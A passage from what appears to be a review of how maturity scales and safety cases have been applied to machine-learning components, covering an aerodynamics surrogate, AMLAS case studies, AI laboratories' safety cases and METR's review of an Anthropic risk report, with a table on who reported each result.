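Accounts of maturity scales being used on learned components are even scarcer. In *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi assessed a neural network trained on a conventional airflow simulation to predict the lift and drag of a wing section. They used Sandia's maturity model to choose what to examine, including the origin of the data, the uncertainty of both the network and the simulation, and agreement with experiments. They also compared the network's accuracy near the edges of its training data with its accuracy further inside, which is useful because designers often want to explore unusual conditions. Their conference abstract gives no maturity levels, so they appear to have used the scale mainly as a list of topics.

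"The ML Test Score", a 2017 paper from Google, also reports that a checklist could help. One experienced team that went through it discovered that a file of about a thousand lines, which prepared its model's inputs, had no tests, a problem people could recognise without agreeing on the right score.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, has a list of objectives for autonomous systems, and users must support these objectives with evidence. After trying the list on several projects, the club clarified one objective and dropped another that had become unnecessary. It still considers the theoretical justification for the list much stronger than the practical one, and does not yet regard the objectives as "proven through use".

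### Safety cases at AI laboratories

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it too had introduced safety cases, along with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It is too early to know whether these reviews will stop a model the company would otherwise have released.

METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 and concluded in November that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to internal data for a separate assessment of that speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help other developers move faster. Readers of that assessment therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

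### Who reported the results

Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the method, the component or both.

| Use | Did the authors include developers of the method? | Did they include developers of the component? |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS on SMIRK | No | Yes |
| Review of AMLAS with two medical companies | Yes | Yes |
| AMLAS on the AI Clinician | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case for Paige Prostate | Yes | Yes |
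| Sandia's scale on the wing surrogate | No, but one works at Sandia | Yes |

Published experience probably makes these methods look easier and more helpful than they are, because teams that gave up on a method halfway, or found it useless, have little reason to write a paper about it. Developers know their systems best, and the SMIRK team was frank about many weaknesses, but none of the studies in the table reports how many hours the work took or what the same team would have found without the method.

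No published study appears to have applied a maturity scale and a safety case separately to the same learned component and compared the results. The nuclear regulator's two timed reviews compared work with and without a framework that combines the two methods. SMIRK would be a good first subject for such a study because its code, data and safety case are all public. One group could grade it on NASA's scale while another reviewed its safety case, to see which group noticed the wrong limit for missed frames and the problem with the construction worker.
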